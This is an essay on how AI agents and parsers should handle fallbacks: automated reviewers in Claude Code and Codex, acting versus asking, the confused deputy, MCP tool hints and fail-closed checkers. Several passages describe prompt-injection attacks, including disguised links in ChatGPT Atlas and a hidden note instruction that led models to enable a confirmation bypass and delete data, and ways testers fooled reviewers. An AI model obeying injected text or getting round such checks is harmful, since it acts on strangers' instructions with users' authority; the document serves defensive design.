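An automated reviewer can also time out or return an answer that the software can't read. When this happens in auto mode, Claude Code blocks the action. Anthropic's error guide covers several such cases, including an unavailable classifier, a reply that doesn't parse, and a separate safety filter that rejects the classifier's request. In the last case, Claude Code tells the agent that the denial doesn't mean the action was judged unsafe.

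Auto mode goes back to asking the user in one case, when the conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier request and Claude Code can't shorten it automatically. An interactive session then shows the user an ordinary prompt. In an unattended session with no way to ask, the action doesn't run.

OpenAI made a similar choice for Codex, its coding agent. Codex normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It must ask for approval to go outside those limits. With auto-review, a second Codex agent answers these requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

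According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex refuses the action if it can't build the reviewer's prompt, the review session fails, or it can't parse the reviewer's answer. It reports a timeout separately, but the action still doesn't run.

| Event | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reviewer's answer doesn't parse | Action doesn't run | Action doesn't run |
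| The review times out | Action doesn't run | Action doesn't run |
| The reviewer keeps refusing | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code asks the user; in an unattended run, it keeps working without the blocked action | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the turn |

Failing closed is less disruptive for Codex because most of its work never reaches the reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 within the sandbox and sent 720 for review. The reviewer refused seven, and Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases.

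In tests with synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went too far and 99.3% of actions caused by three types of prompt injection. These results aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which came from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues also found that testers could sometimes mislead the reviewer into approving a command. Refusing unreadable answers doesn't prevent this, because a mistaken approval is still readable.

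## Why is the most powerful reading the wrong default?

People who type something other than a web address into a browser with a built-in assistant often want the assistant. A program that treats all unclear text as a command will therefore often guess right, and each correct guess spares the user a clarifying question. Whether guessing is worthwhile depends on how often the program guesses wrong and how much harm the wrong guesses cause.

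### A simple cost model

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose an input has a powerful reading, such as a command to an agent, and a weaker one, such as a web address. The program can act on the powerful reading, or it can refuse and ask the user to try again. Let

- *p* be the probability that the user meant the powerful reading,
- *h* be the harm of acting on it when the user didn't mean it, and
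- *c* be the cost of refusing and asking again.

Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)h, because it does harm h whenever the guess is wrong. Asking costs c whatever the user meant. So refusing is better when

(1 − p)h > c

and acting is better only if p is greater than 1 − c/h. If one interruption costs 1, the thresholds look like this:

| What a wrong guess does | h | Act only if p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
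| Opens an unwanted chat window | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sends a private note to the wrong colleague | 100 | 0.99 |
| Deletes a folder that has no backup | 10,000 | 0.9999 |

Suppose wrongly deleting a folder does 10,000 times as much harm as stopping to ask the user. Then even a program that guesses right 99.9% of the time does ten times as much expected harm per input by guessing as it would by asking.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which Horvitz wrote at Microsoft Research in 1999, gives a more general version of this argument. Its example is LookOut, a program that read an email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, opened the calendar and tried to fill in an appointment if it was above a higher one, and asked the user if it was in between. The thresholds could change with the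 situation, since an unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work. LookOut could guess fairly freely because the user could correct an appointment before saving it.

### What the model leaves out

The burden of asking varies. Anthropic's experiment with testers suggested that people who have answered fifty prompts read the next one less carefully. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention, so a question about one task uses attention that the others might need. However, an agent can continue work that doesn't depend on the answer while it waits.

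The model also leaves out the chance that a person answers a question wrongly. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised agents, includes that chance along with a fixed penalty for asking. It proves that asking can still do better than any rule based only on the information the agent already has, because the answer adds information. This result is theoretical and doesn't show how accurately real users answer, but it explains why a better parser can't always replace a question. If the same words can express two different wishes, analysing them more closely won't reveal which one the user had.

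A single number for harm doesn't distinguish mistakes that people can undo from those they can't. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an irreversible action can remove options the agent would have needed later, so a threshold that works for one decision may not be best over a whole task.

A more basic objection to trading harm against convenience comes from Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Proactive Service Agents* that no benefit is large enough to make up for missing authorization. In their framework, the agent first rules out any action that the user hasn't verifiably permitted or that carries too high a chance of severe loss. It then compares costs and benefits only among the remaining actions. If the agent doesn't know whether it has permission, it can't carry out the action, but it can still ask. This seems right for anything involving someone's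 accounts, because a program can be 99.995% sure it may empty a bank account without having permission to do so.

All of this concerns h and c. The estimate of p has a different problem, because the fallback itself can change it.

### Why past frequencies don't settle p

Suppose a browser company estimates p by counting. It examines 100,000 inputs that its parser couldn't classify and finds that users meant 99,995 of them as commands. Its estimate of p is therefore 0.99995, just above the threshold for deleting folders. The expected harm of treating an input as a command is 0.5, half the harm of asking the user, so the company decides to send all unclassifiable text to the agent.

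This decision is sound only if future failures resemble past ones. Once the fallback exists, strangers have a reason to write text that fails to parse, because such text reaches the agent. If their texts make up one in 1,000 failures, the expected harm rises to more than 10 per input. The harm of each wrong guess probably rises too, because attackers choose instructions that will do damage, and typing errors rarely contain destructive instructions.

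The company's figures could be accurate and still be a bad guide, because they describe honest mistakes, and the inputs that fail to parse are no longer a random sample of those mistakes.

Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, uses the name "Murphy's computer" for the random errors that a reliable program has to cope with. For the problems of security engineers, he uses "programming Satan's computer", a phrase Anderson coined in a paper with Roger Needham.

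Attackers have pushed other kinds of software into their fallbacks. The overflow in MITRE's network switch example can result from an attack. MITRE also lists a web browser that restricted which network address a site's name could refer to, but relaxed the restriction when connection attempts failed. An attacker could use this to get around the same-origin policy.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested prompt injection defences against a fixed set of attacks, then against attackers who could see the results and revise their text. Some defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against the adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used only 40 of 420 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the true gap is probably smaller. The paper didn't test parsers, but a parser may be an easier target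 than these defences because it usually treats the same text the same way every time.

The argument is weaker when strangers can't supply the input, as with systemd's unit files, or can't cause the failure, as with Craft CMS's database. Past frequencies are then a better guide, though a wrong guess may still do unacceptable harm.

### The confused deputy

Even a program that estimates p well can be wrong about whose authority it is using. Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

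Tymshare had a compiler that let users name a file for debugging information. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records with debugging information. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, even though the user did not.

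Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but each version of the check failed. Refusing every file outside the user's own directory would block useful requests, and refusing the system directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added a new one. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra permission.

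The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and the company, and no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare added a way to choose between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that identify a file and permit its use. A user who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and this user had no ticket for the billing records.

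Agents have a messier version of the same problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent's decisions are probabilistic, its authority comes through a chain of people and programs, and the malicious request may be a sentence in an email. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. The agent finds a payment request in one message and passes it to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

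*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that, on behalf of a user, uses a resource that the agent is allowed to access but the user is not. Hardy's compiler fits this definition, as does an agent that uses its own access to look up everyone's salary for an employee who has no access to the salary database.

The Atlas case differs from Hardy's because Atlas users are allowed to delete their own files. An Atlas user who pasted a disguised link had the authority to delete them but hadn't written the instruction to do so. Hardy's user wrote the file name but lacked the authority, so a permissions check would have caught that case and missed the Atlas one. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes both cases: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

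The disguised link in Atlas showed that a text field can identify who submitted text, but not who wrote it. If a program treats the submitter as the writer, anyone who can get a user to paste something can act with that user's authority.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the NCSC passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a language model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model reading a stranger's email should then have only the tools the user would give a stranger. A model reading pasted text would likewise have only the privileges of the text's author, though the browser often doesn't know who that is.

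### A rule for fallbacks

If a program can't trust its estimate of p, it needs a fallback that is acceptable whichever reading the user meant. That leads to the following rule: *a fallback should carry no more authority than the least powerful reading the input admits, and where the readings can't be ranked, the program should refuse.*

Let A(r) be the set of permissions a program would use if it acted on reading r. One reading is no more powerful than another if its set is contained in the other's. The user meant one of the readings, but the program doesn't know which, so to be sure of staying within what the user meant, it must use only permissions that belong to A(r) for every reading r. If one reading's set is contained in all the others, the program can safely act on that reading. If the user wanted something more powerful, they have to ask again, a loss of roughly c.

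Sometimes no reading is the narrowest. If someone tells an agent to send a contract to Sam and the address book lists two Sams, each reading discloses the contract to a different person. The agent could prepare a draft, since both readings permit that, but it should not send anything until it knows which Sam is meant. If an input fits no recognised form, it has no readings to supply permissions, so the rule grants none, as fail-safe defaults would.

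The permissions listed for each reading have to match what the program will actually do, since even ignoring a line can add permissions. systemd ignored the line User=0day and ran the service as root. No plausible reading of that line asked for root, so systemd should have refused to start the service. A web address with a missing slash can be read as a request only to open a page, so Atlas should not have given the text an agent's authority.

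LookOut did something similar in 1999. When it couldn't identify a date in a message, it showed the most relevant day, week or month of the calendar and left the user to make the appointment. Horvitz recommended a preference for "doing less" but doing it correctly, partly because it spares people from undoing things.

The rule is stricter than the cost model. When the harm is small and the program can estimate p, the rule forbids some guesses that would be worthwhile on average.

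### Doesn't ordinary language always require guessing?

People rarely say exactly what they want done. "Notify the customer" may mean drafting a message, sending it, logging something or requesting approval (Armesto and Kolb, 2026, *Toward a Science of Intent*). An agent that refused every ambiguous instruction would be useless, and Armesto and Kolb count it as a failure when an agent escalates a trivial, reversible action that it was allowed to take.

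But most guesses don't affect authority. If someone asks for a song that has two recordings, playing either one needs the same permission, so the rule lets the program pick. In the customer example, the agent can write a draft and show it to the user.

People also give some weight to how serious a mistake would be. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 118 people rated how likely they would be to act on a request or ask a question first. In one scenario, a friend asked them to get a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. In others, the possible mistake was more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Across the scenarios, a little uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, and more uncertainty made no further difference. The risk of a more serious mistake also made people more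 inclined to ask, but it had a much smaller effect than uncertainty did.

This supports the view that asking is a normal part of following instructions. It gives less reason to trust people's sense of risk, and the scenarios were imaginary. The participants also had an advantage over a program, because the instructions told them that the speaker shared their goals, so they didn't have to consider whether a stranger had written the request.

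The objection does show that the word "admits" is a weakness in the rule. Almost any command has some far-fetched harmless reading. "Delete the old drafts" could be a note the user was writing to themselves. If readings like that counted, no agent could delete anything. So a program needs a standard for which readings are plausible enough, and that standard is partly a judgment about p. Armesto and Kolb suggest requiring more confidence for more severe actions, though they offer this as a framework and have no data on how well it works. The rule is most precise where a format has a grammar, as web addresses do, and becomes less precise as the input gets closer to conversation.

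### Isn't a single input field worth the risk?

Many people like having a single field, which saves them from deciding where to type. The rule allows this as long as there is some evidence that the user meant the text as a command. Users can provide that evidence by choosing the assistant from a list, as they do in Firefox's main address bar.

An extra keypress would be annoying in a product people use mainly for chat. But answering a question takes much less authority than operating someone's accounts, so a browser could send unclear text to a chatbot that has no tools and require the keypress only before an agent starts to act. This would keep most of the convenience.

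### Why not check authority at the action instead?

Perhaps the parser's guess doesn't matter if a separate check runs before each action. If the agent tries to delete a folder and the check blocks it, the earlier mistake does no harm. The check also covers actions that go wrong for other reasons, such as prompt injection in a web page the user asked the agent to read. David C likewise recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do, rather than relying on keeping malicious text away from the model.

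*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues for such checks in detail. It distinguishes which tools an agent has from how it may use them. An agent may need a tool that changes where a merchant's payments go, but that doesn't mean it should be able to send them to any account. The paper's program, ScopeGate, compares each proposed action with rules that a human operator has written and the model can't alter. In a demonstration, a compromised model proposed changing the payout account to an attacker's. The agent framework LangChain made the change with its default settings, while ScopeGate refused because the account wasn't on the operator's list.

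ScopeGate also blocked all 29 unauthorised actions that an adaptive attacker proposed in a 40-round test, and it allowed all ten harmless actions in another test. These are small tests of the author's own program, but the design is sensible. Developers should adopt checks like this whatever their parsers do.

Developers can't assume that their framework or toolkit already checks each action an agent takes. Mellafe Zuvic examined LangChain and its companion LangGraph, the framework LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All of them let developers limit which tools an agent has, but none, by default, checked the specific values in each action against a policy and refused the action if the check failed.

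It's also unclear how well such checks withstand a determined attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test in which the attacker knows the policy and optimises against it, but describes the outcome as not yet known.

Permission to do something doesn't show that the user asked for it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves a version of this for leaks. A check that ignores what an agent sends and how much can't prevent a leak to a destination that the agent may use and outsiders can observe. If an agent may post on a public forum, a check on permissions alone will let it post a confidential document as well as a helpful reply.

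ScopeGate does well with payouts because an operator can list the right accounts in advance. A personal assistant gets new requests every day, and its user is allowed to delete any of their own files. Whether a particular deletion is right depends on what the user asked for, and the check usually gets this from the parser. If the parser has recorded a stranger's text as the user's request, the deletion will look like what the user wanted. The parser's guess is harmless only if the check can find out what the user meant without relying on the parser, such as by asking them.

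The check also has to parse its own input. An early version of ScopeGate refused a payment only if the amount was above a maximum. It therefore let through an amount of "NaN" ("not a number"), a special value that is neither above nor below any limit. Mellafe Zuvic found the fault in testing and changed the rule to require a finite number within the permitted range.

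## What should an interface do with an input it cannot classify?

A browser that can't tell whether some text is an address or a command can show an error and wait for the user to try again. After finding the flaw in ChatGPT Atlas, Jordà recommended this along with other changes that a browser maker could adopt separately.

| Recommendation | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
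| Parse addresses strictly, refuse doubtful ones, and never switch silently to command mode | A broken address reaches the agent | The text may not look like an address at all |
| Make the user choose between "Navigate" and "Ask" | The browser guesses what the user wanted | The user may choose Ask and paste a stranger's text |
| Ask for confirmation before the agent uses tools or acts across sites | A misrouted command takes effect at once | The user may approve by habit |
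| Label text with its source | Software treats words from an address as words the user typed | The model may ignore the label |
| Refuse input that mixes an address with instructions | A disguised link passes as a request | Some honest requests also mix the two |

Either of the first two would have stopped the attack that NeuralTrust demonstrated, and neither depends on a model recognising a malicious instruction.

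Confirmation mainly helps someone who has chosen Ask and pasted text they haven't read. Many people approve prompts without thinking, as Anthropic's experiment with testers showed. But a prompt might get more attention here, because someone who expected a page to open would probably be surprised by a request to use their cloud storage.

Jordà's labels would distinguish text the user typed from text taken out of an address, "so the model cannot be confused". But a model can ignore a label, and labels had mixed results in the repairs by Weng and colleagues. Ordinary code can use the labels more reliably, for example by not starting the agent on pasted text until the user confirms, though the labels would then also have to distinguish pasted text from typed text.

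Jordà also suggested filtering instructions out of address-like text before it reaches a model, but recognising those instructions is difficult. A browser doesn't need the filter if it never sends a model the addresses it cannot parse.

Another suggestion is to standardise spaces, capital letters and look-alike characters before classifying the text, so that disguising it doesn't change the result. The browser should use the standardised copy only for classification, because capital letters can matter in the address it opens.

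### How strict is a strict parser?

Browsers follow a standard for web addresses maintained by WHATWG, a group that writes several of the web's core standards. Van Kesteren (2018), an editor of the standard, explained that its parser also accepts some invalid addresses. The parser flags these with a "validation error" and continues, and it reports "failure" only for text it can't accept at all.

The W3C bug report *Only if the URL parser returns failure should this abort* (2013) gives a space in an address's path, the part after the site's name, as an example of an error that shouldn't cause an abort. So if someone types a sentence after a working address, the parser can treat the whole sentence as part of the path. The browser then requests a page with a very long name, and the site probably returns a "not found" error.

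That outcome is confusing but harmless. However, a browser that reacts only to failures would not detect the sentence. A strict field has to reject text with validation errors too.

### A decision procedure for the field

For example, a design could combine several of these ideas. The field has an Ask button, and pressing Enter never sends anything to the assistant.

```
if the user chose Ask:
    send the text to the assistant
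    confirm with the user before it does more than read this page
else if the text is an address with no validation errors:
    open the page
else if the text starts like an address:
    refuse, and show what is wrong
else:
    search the web for the text
```

Text starts like an address if it begins with "http:", "https:" or "www." If someone types a single word with a dot in it, such as example.com, the browser adds "https://" before checking it.

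| Input | Outcome | Message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| https://example.com/menu | The page opens | None |
| https:/example.com/menu | Nothing opens | "This address is missing a slash. Open https://example.com/menu?" |
| library opening hours | A web search runs | "Showing search results. To use the assistant, choose Ask." |
| summarise this page (with Ask chosen) | The assistant summarises the page | None |
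| https://example.com/menu and list the vegetarian dishes | Nothing opens | "There are other words after this address. Open only https://example.com/menu?" |

If the user forgets to choose Ask before typing "summarise this page", they get search results. This is a nuisance and sends their words to a search company, which is what the Smart Window tester complained about in Firefox. But no agent has acted in the user's accounts.

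An honest user could easily have typed the last input. The browser refuses it just because a space follows the address, without working out whether the extra words are an instruction. The user can choose Ask and resend the same text, and the assistant can then open the menu. If Ask mode also refused mixed input, people could not ask about a page by giving its address.

The error message shouldn't include a button that sends the whole text to the assistant. Users who wanted to get past the error would press it, which would restore the old fallback with one extra click.

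The test for text that starts like an address is crude, but its mistakes do little harm. Unless the user chooses Ask, the browser can only open a page, show an error or run a search, so the fallback follows the least-authority rule. A user could still choose Ask and paste a stranger's text, and then only the confirmation would protect them.

### Blocking when the verdict is unreadable

An omnibox can refuse an input with fairly little disruption because the user is there to try again. Refusals are more disruptive when a checker examines every message, since each mistaken one interrupts somebody's work.

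*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a checker of this kind for coding agents. It screens developers' prompts to keep passwords, personal data and company secrets from reaching the agent's model. A separate language model reads each prompt alongside a 106-line policy, written in ordinary language so that non-engineers can edit it. The checking model should reply in JSON with "allow", "block" or "review".

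PolicyGuard's design blocks the prompt if any of these happens:

- The model takes more than ten seconds to reply.
- The service reports an error.
- The reply isn't valid JSON.
- The reply contains a decision that PolicyGuard doesn't recognise.

Gemini CLI's safety checker allows the action after comparable failures. Park and colleagues chose to block because a developer can rewrite a blocked prompt but can't take back a leaked password.

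In a single test, PolicyGuard correctly classified 96.8% of 927 prompts that had been kept out of its development. It stopped 355 of the 368 sensitive prompts and wrongly blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones (17 prompts). Seven of those 17 were questions about procedures, such as how to replace access keys. The median check took 669 milliseconds, and 95% finished within 2.4 seconds.

The prompts were synthetic, and Park and colleagues didn't specifically test whether attackers could fool the classifier, so it may do worse in real use. The results measure the model's judgment more than the refusal rules, because the paper doesn't report how often a timeout or service error blocked a prompt.

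PolicyGuard's design blocks a prompt when the model's reply is not valid JSON. About 10% of replies in the test were invalid, but PolicyGuard used "fallback extraction" to recover a decision from them instead of blocking the prompts. If the invalid replies were spread evenly across the prompts, blocking them all would have raised the rate of false blocks from 3% to about 13%. The reported accuracy therefore applies to a more lenient program than the one in the design.

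Whether this was safe depends on how the extraction works, which Park and colleagues don't explain. If it searches for the word "allow", it could treat a refusal as permission, much as Codewhale treated a refusal as a program. A more careful version would accept "block" from a malformed reply but accept "allow" only from a valid one.

Asking the model again before refusing would also be sensible. A retry would usually take less than a second, and many format errors might not happen twice. Another option is to change the model. Two of the other three models in the study always returned valid JSON, but they caught fewer of the sensitive prompts (89.7% and 86.4%, compared with 96.5%).

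### Marking what a reader must understand

An old version of systemd can't determine whether an unrecognized setting adds a feature or a restriction, but the person who writes the setting usually can. A *must-understand marker* lets the writer instruct the program to reject the input if it doesn't recognize a particular part.

Signed web tokens have such a marker. A website can issue a token when someone logs in that records, for example, their name and role. A cryptographic signature lets other programs detect any change to the token. *JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (RFC 7515; Jones, 2015) specifies the format and lets a token's header carry fields that the standard doesn't define. A program normally ignores any such field it doesn't recognize.

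The header can also contain a field called "crit", short for "critical", which lists the extra fields that a program reading the token must understand. If the program doesn't understand and support every one of them, the token is invalid. The standard's example adds an expiry time to a token and lists it as critical, so a program that can't interpret the expiry time has to reject the token. If the expiry time were not listed as critical, the program would ignore it and might accept the token after it expired.

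The signature has to cover the "crit" field. Otherwise, someone could remove the marker and make the token easier to use, which is the problem nono had with deleted security files.

(systemd's hyphen does the reverse, asking the reader to tolerate an error.)

Marking a field as critical is useless if the software reading the token doesn't check the mark. GitHub's *fast-jwt accepts unknown `crit` header extensions (RFC 7515 violation)* (April 2026) disclosed this flaw in fast-jwt, a JavaScript token library. Versions up to 6.1.0 accepted tokens with critical fields that the library didn't support. In the advisory's example, fast-jwt accepted a token with a made-up critical field requiring the user to log in with a second factor, such as a code from their phone. Another library, jose, rejected the same token.

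fast-jwt still checked signatures, so the flaw didn't let an attacker invent a token. The attacker needed a real one, and the harm depended on what its critical fields were supposed to enforce. Some tokens, for instance, work only for a program that holds a particular secret key, which makes a stolen token useless to the thief. If the reader ignores that requirement, the stolen token works.

The GCVE record gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, which is high. That seems fair for services that rely on critical fields, but the flaw doesn't affect services that never use them. The day after the record appeared, CISA noted a public demonstration of the flaw but no active exploitation.

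Miggo's *CVE-2025-59420* describes the same flaw in a Python library. It points out that a company may use different libraries in different places. Its gateway could then reject a token that a server behind it accepts, which is another parser differential.

Two libraries made this mistake, and it is an easy one to make. Code that ignores unknown fields also ignores the marker unless somebody writes a check for it, and every ordinary token works without that check. A test with a made-up critical field would catch the omission. The suggested fix for fast-jwt is to keep a short list of supported extensions and return an error for anything else, which is a fail-safe default.

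Agents could use similar markers when they pass work to each other. In the earlier invoice example, one agent sent another a payment request without mentioning that the task was read-only. If the first agent had attached a critical "read-only" field, the second would have had to obey the restriction or refuse the task. The marker wouldn't help if the first agent didn't attach it.

### What to assume about a tool with no label

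The program running an agent also needs a default for tools that their makers have not marked. Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a *server* to offer tools to this program, called the *client*. The MCP project released the current version on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

In the Model Context Protocol, a server can attach four optional hints to each tool. The schema specifies what a client should assume if a hint is missing.

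| Hint | Assumption if it is missing | What a cautious client does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only | The tool can change things | Doesn't skip approval |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things | Asks before calling it |
| Idempotent (repeating a call has no further effect) | Repeating a call may have another effect | Doesn't retry automatically after an error |
| Open-world (reaches outside systems) | The tool may reach outside systems | Treats its results as possibly containing a stranger's text |

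If a tool called "tidy" has no labels, the client should assume that it might delete files. In a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, maintainers called these defaults "deliberately cautious". They had made the labels optional so that servers would be easy to write, and they acknowledged that many servers leave them out.

A false label is harder to handle than a missing one. A malicious server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, so the schema includes a warning that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from a server they don't trust. In practice, the danger comes mostly from hints that remove a check. A client that mistakes a read-only tool for a destructive one shows the user an unnecessary prompt, but the opposite mistake may let a tool delete files without any prompt.

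Missing labels are common. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected descriptions of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry and found no hints on 26% of them. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and labelled them all. Among the remaining tools, 47% had no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers. On each server, either all the tools had hints or none did, which suggests that developers don't usually decide tool by tool whether to add them.

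The cautious defaults would cover these tools if clients followed them, but most clients don't. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 popular open-source clients, including finished applications and toolkits for building agents. By default, 32 have no approval step for an ordinary MCP tool. Only one, OpenAI's Codex command-line agent, uses the hints to decide whether to ask for approval of a destructive tool.

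Yao and colleagues then paired a sample of 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications. In an estimated 60.7% of pairs, the tool would run without anyone's approval. If the applications asked for approval before running any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. The tools in that 5.4% are destructive but have labels that suggest they are safe.

The 5.4% is probably too low, because the software that searched for destructive tools missed most of them. Including the missed tools raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 clients. Following the protocol's existing defaults would still make a very large difference, but users would see more prompts. For tools that the search wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which the application prompts the user would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

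Some servers send a confirmation question to the client, which has to show it to the user, but many clients can't. Yao and colleagues found 168 destructive tools that send such a question by default. When the client can't show it, 38 of them don't run and 30 run anyway. The other 100 instead accept a confirmation setting that the model can switch on by itself.

That setting gives very little protection. In one test, a list of notes that the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete a second note. The hidden text didn't mention the confirmation setting, but the low-cost models tested switched it on and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts.

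A server shouldn't refuse every time it can't request the user's approval, because the client may already have obtained it and the server has no way to check. If every destructive tool refused in that situation, 71% of pairs would end in a refusal, sometimes just after the user had approved the action. Yao and colleagues suggest letting a client declare that it requests approval itself, so that a server could refuse only when neither side had done so.

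### Falling back to a weaker model

Some fallbacks reduce the model's capability without changing its authority. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes one for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Automated classifiers check each request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. If they flag certain kinds of risky cybersecurity work, such as writing exploits, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. With Opus 5.5, some requests about biology or developing advanced language models also go to Opus 5. Claude blocks attempts to extract its internal reasoning outright.

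The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. They can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation until they edit the request or send it to a weaker model themselves.

A risk classifier triggers the fallback here, not a parse failure. Claude may fully understand a request for an exploit, but the classifier flags it because of what a more capable model could contribute. A weaker model is a reasonable fallback because it can still help with legitimate work while offering less to someone planning an attack.

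Automatically switching to a weaker model would be a poor fallback for an ambiguous command. Automatic switching also applies in Claude Code, and Anthropic doesn't describe any change to the agent's tools or permissions when the model changes. With the same permissions, a weaker model can delete the same folder the better model could. If it is unclear whether the user gave a command at all, the program should keep the better model and take away its tools until the user confirms.

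Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's API have to set up the switching themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns HTTP status 200, the standard code for success, with a field giving the reason the model stopped. A program has to read that field too, because if it checks only the status code, it could treat the block as a normal reply.

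## What does failing closed cost, and when is failing open right?

Some developers design their tools to fail open. One tool scans programmers' prompts to a model, and the model's replies, for security problems. According to its design notes, *Design Decisions*, it lets the text through if the scanning service is down, if it can't parse its input, or if its own code crashes. The notes call scanning "a guardrail, not a gate" and justify failing open by saying that infrastructure trouble should never block a developer's work.

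This argument is stronger than it may sound, because most of what agents do is harmless. In OpenAI's illustrative figures, Codex's automated reviewer refused only about 1% of the actions it received. If that reviewer went down and Codex refused everything, it would block about 100 acceptable actions for every bad one. Under the cost model, refusing everything is worthwhile only if a bad action does, on average, more than about 100 times as much harm as a needless refusal. That is easily true of wiping a company's database but not of leaving a file badly formatted.

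A needless refusal also does more harm during an outage than at other times. Normally the user can rephrase a request and carry on, but when the checker is down, every retry fails too. An agent left running overnight may stop at 1 a.m. and have no finished work by 8.

Failing closed also means that anyone who can overload the checker, or send it input that crashes it, can stop every agent that depends on it.

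Some users will also switch the protection off. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, supports hooks like Claude Code's. In May 2026 a user reported in *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed* that Cursor had begun to treat an empty reply from a hook ("null") as invalid and block the action, which earlier versions had allowed. The user called Cursor "unusable". Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and suggested a different form of empty reply. A less patient user might have deleted the hook, much as people turn off approval prompts that appear too often.

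### What refusal cost in one service

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) measured some of these costs in Oathpost, a service that decides whether agents' tool calls may run. Oathpost saves a record of each decision in a database before it answers, and returns an error if it can't reach a decision or save the record.

The client, a code library wrapped around the agent's tools, then follows one of two settings. Under "closed", it refuses the call. Under "open_with_alert", it records in a local file that the call is running without a decision, then lets it run.

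Oathpost also distinguishes between *enforcing* roles, which the policy binds, and *observing* roles. For an observing role, Oathpost only records what the policy would have decided and lets the call run even if the policy would have denied it. Oathpost's documentation recommends "closed" for every enforcing role, but the default is "open_with_alert". So if a company forbids its agent to issue refunds over $500 and leaves the other settings alone, the rule isn't enforced when the database is down.

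The default also weakens the service's own decisions. To apply rate limits, Oathpost counts recent calls in a separate store. If that store fails, Oathpost refuses requests from enforcing roles set to "closed". For all other roles, it treats the counts as zero and still makes a decision, so an enforcing role left on the default could exceed its limit with the service's approval. Oathpost records the affected rules as not applicable and notes that it did not evaluate them. This again confuses unreadable with not applicable, but here a reader can tell from the record.

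Shaw sent Oathpost 155,946 requests in 70 runs, most of them with a deliberate fault such as a crashed database or a full disk. Every decision that reached a client had a matching record. In a separate test, Shaw made 17,810 calls through the real client library, with three kinds of crash. No call from a "closed" enforcing role ran without a recorded approval.

The cost was that Oathpost refused most requests while a fault lasted, usually 20 seconds.

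| Fault | Requests from the "closed" role that got a decision |
| --- | --- |
| Database crashed | 132 of 1,380 (10%) |
| Database slowed by a tenth of a second per exchange | 173 of 1,415 (12%) |
| No disk space left for records | 486 of 1,362 (36%) |
| Program that evaluates the rules crashed | 21 of 1,380 (2%) |
| Store of recent counts crashed | 79 of 1,382 (6%) |

The slow database was nearly as bad as the crashed one, because saving a record takes several exchanges with the database and the customer's other records have to wait until the save finishes. A checker can therefore become useless even when nothing has crashed. Service usually recovered about a second after the fault ended.

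The delay in normal use was small. At 20 requests a second, half of the decisions took 28 milliseconds or less, and saving the record accounted for about 45% of the server's time. One customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second before the slowest 1% took more than half a second. Shaw tried answering without waiting for the database to write to disk. Each decision took about 2.4 milliseconds less, but in five database crashes Oathpost lost the records of seven decisions it had already sent.

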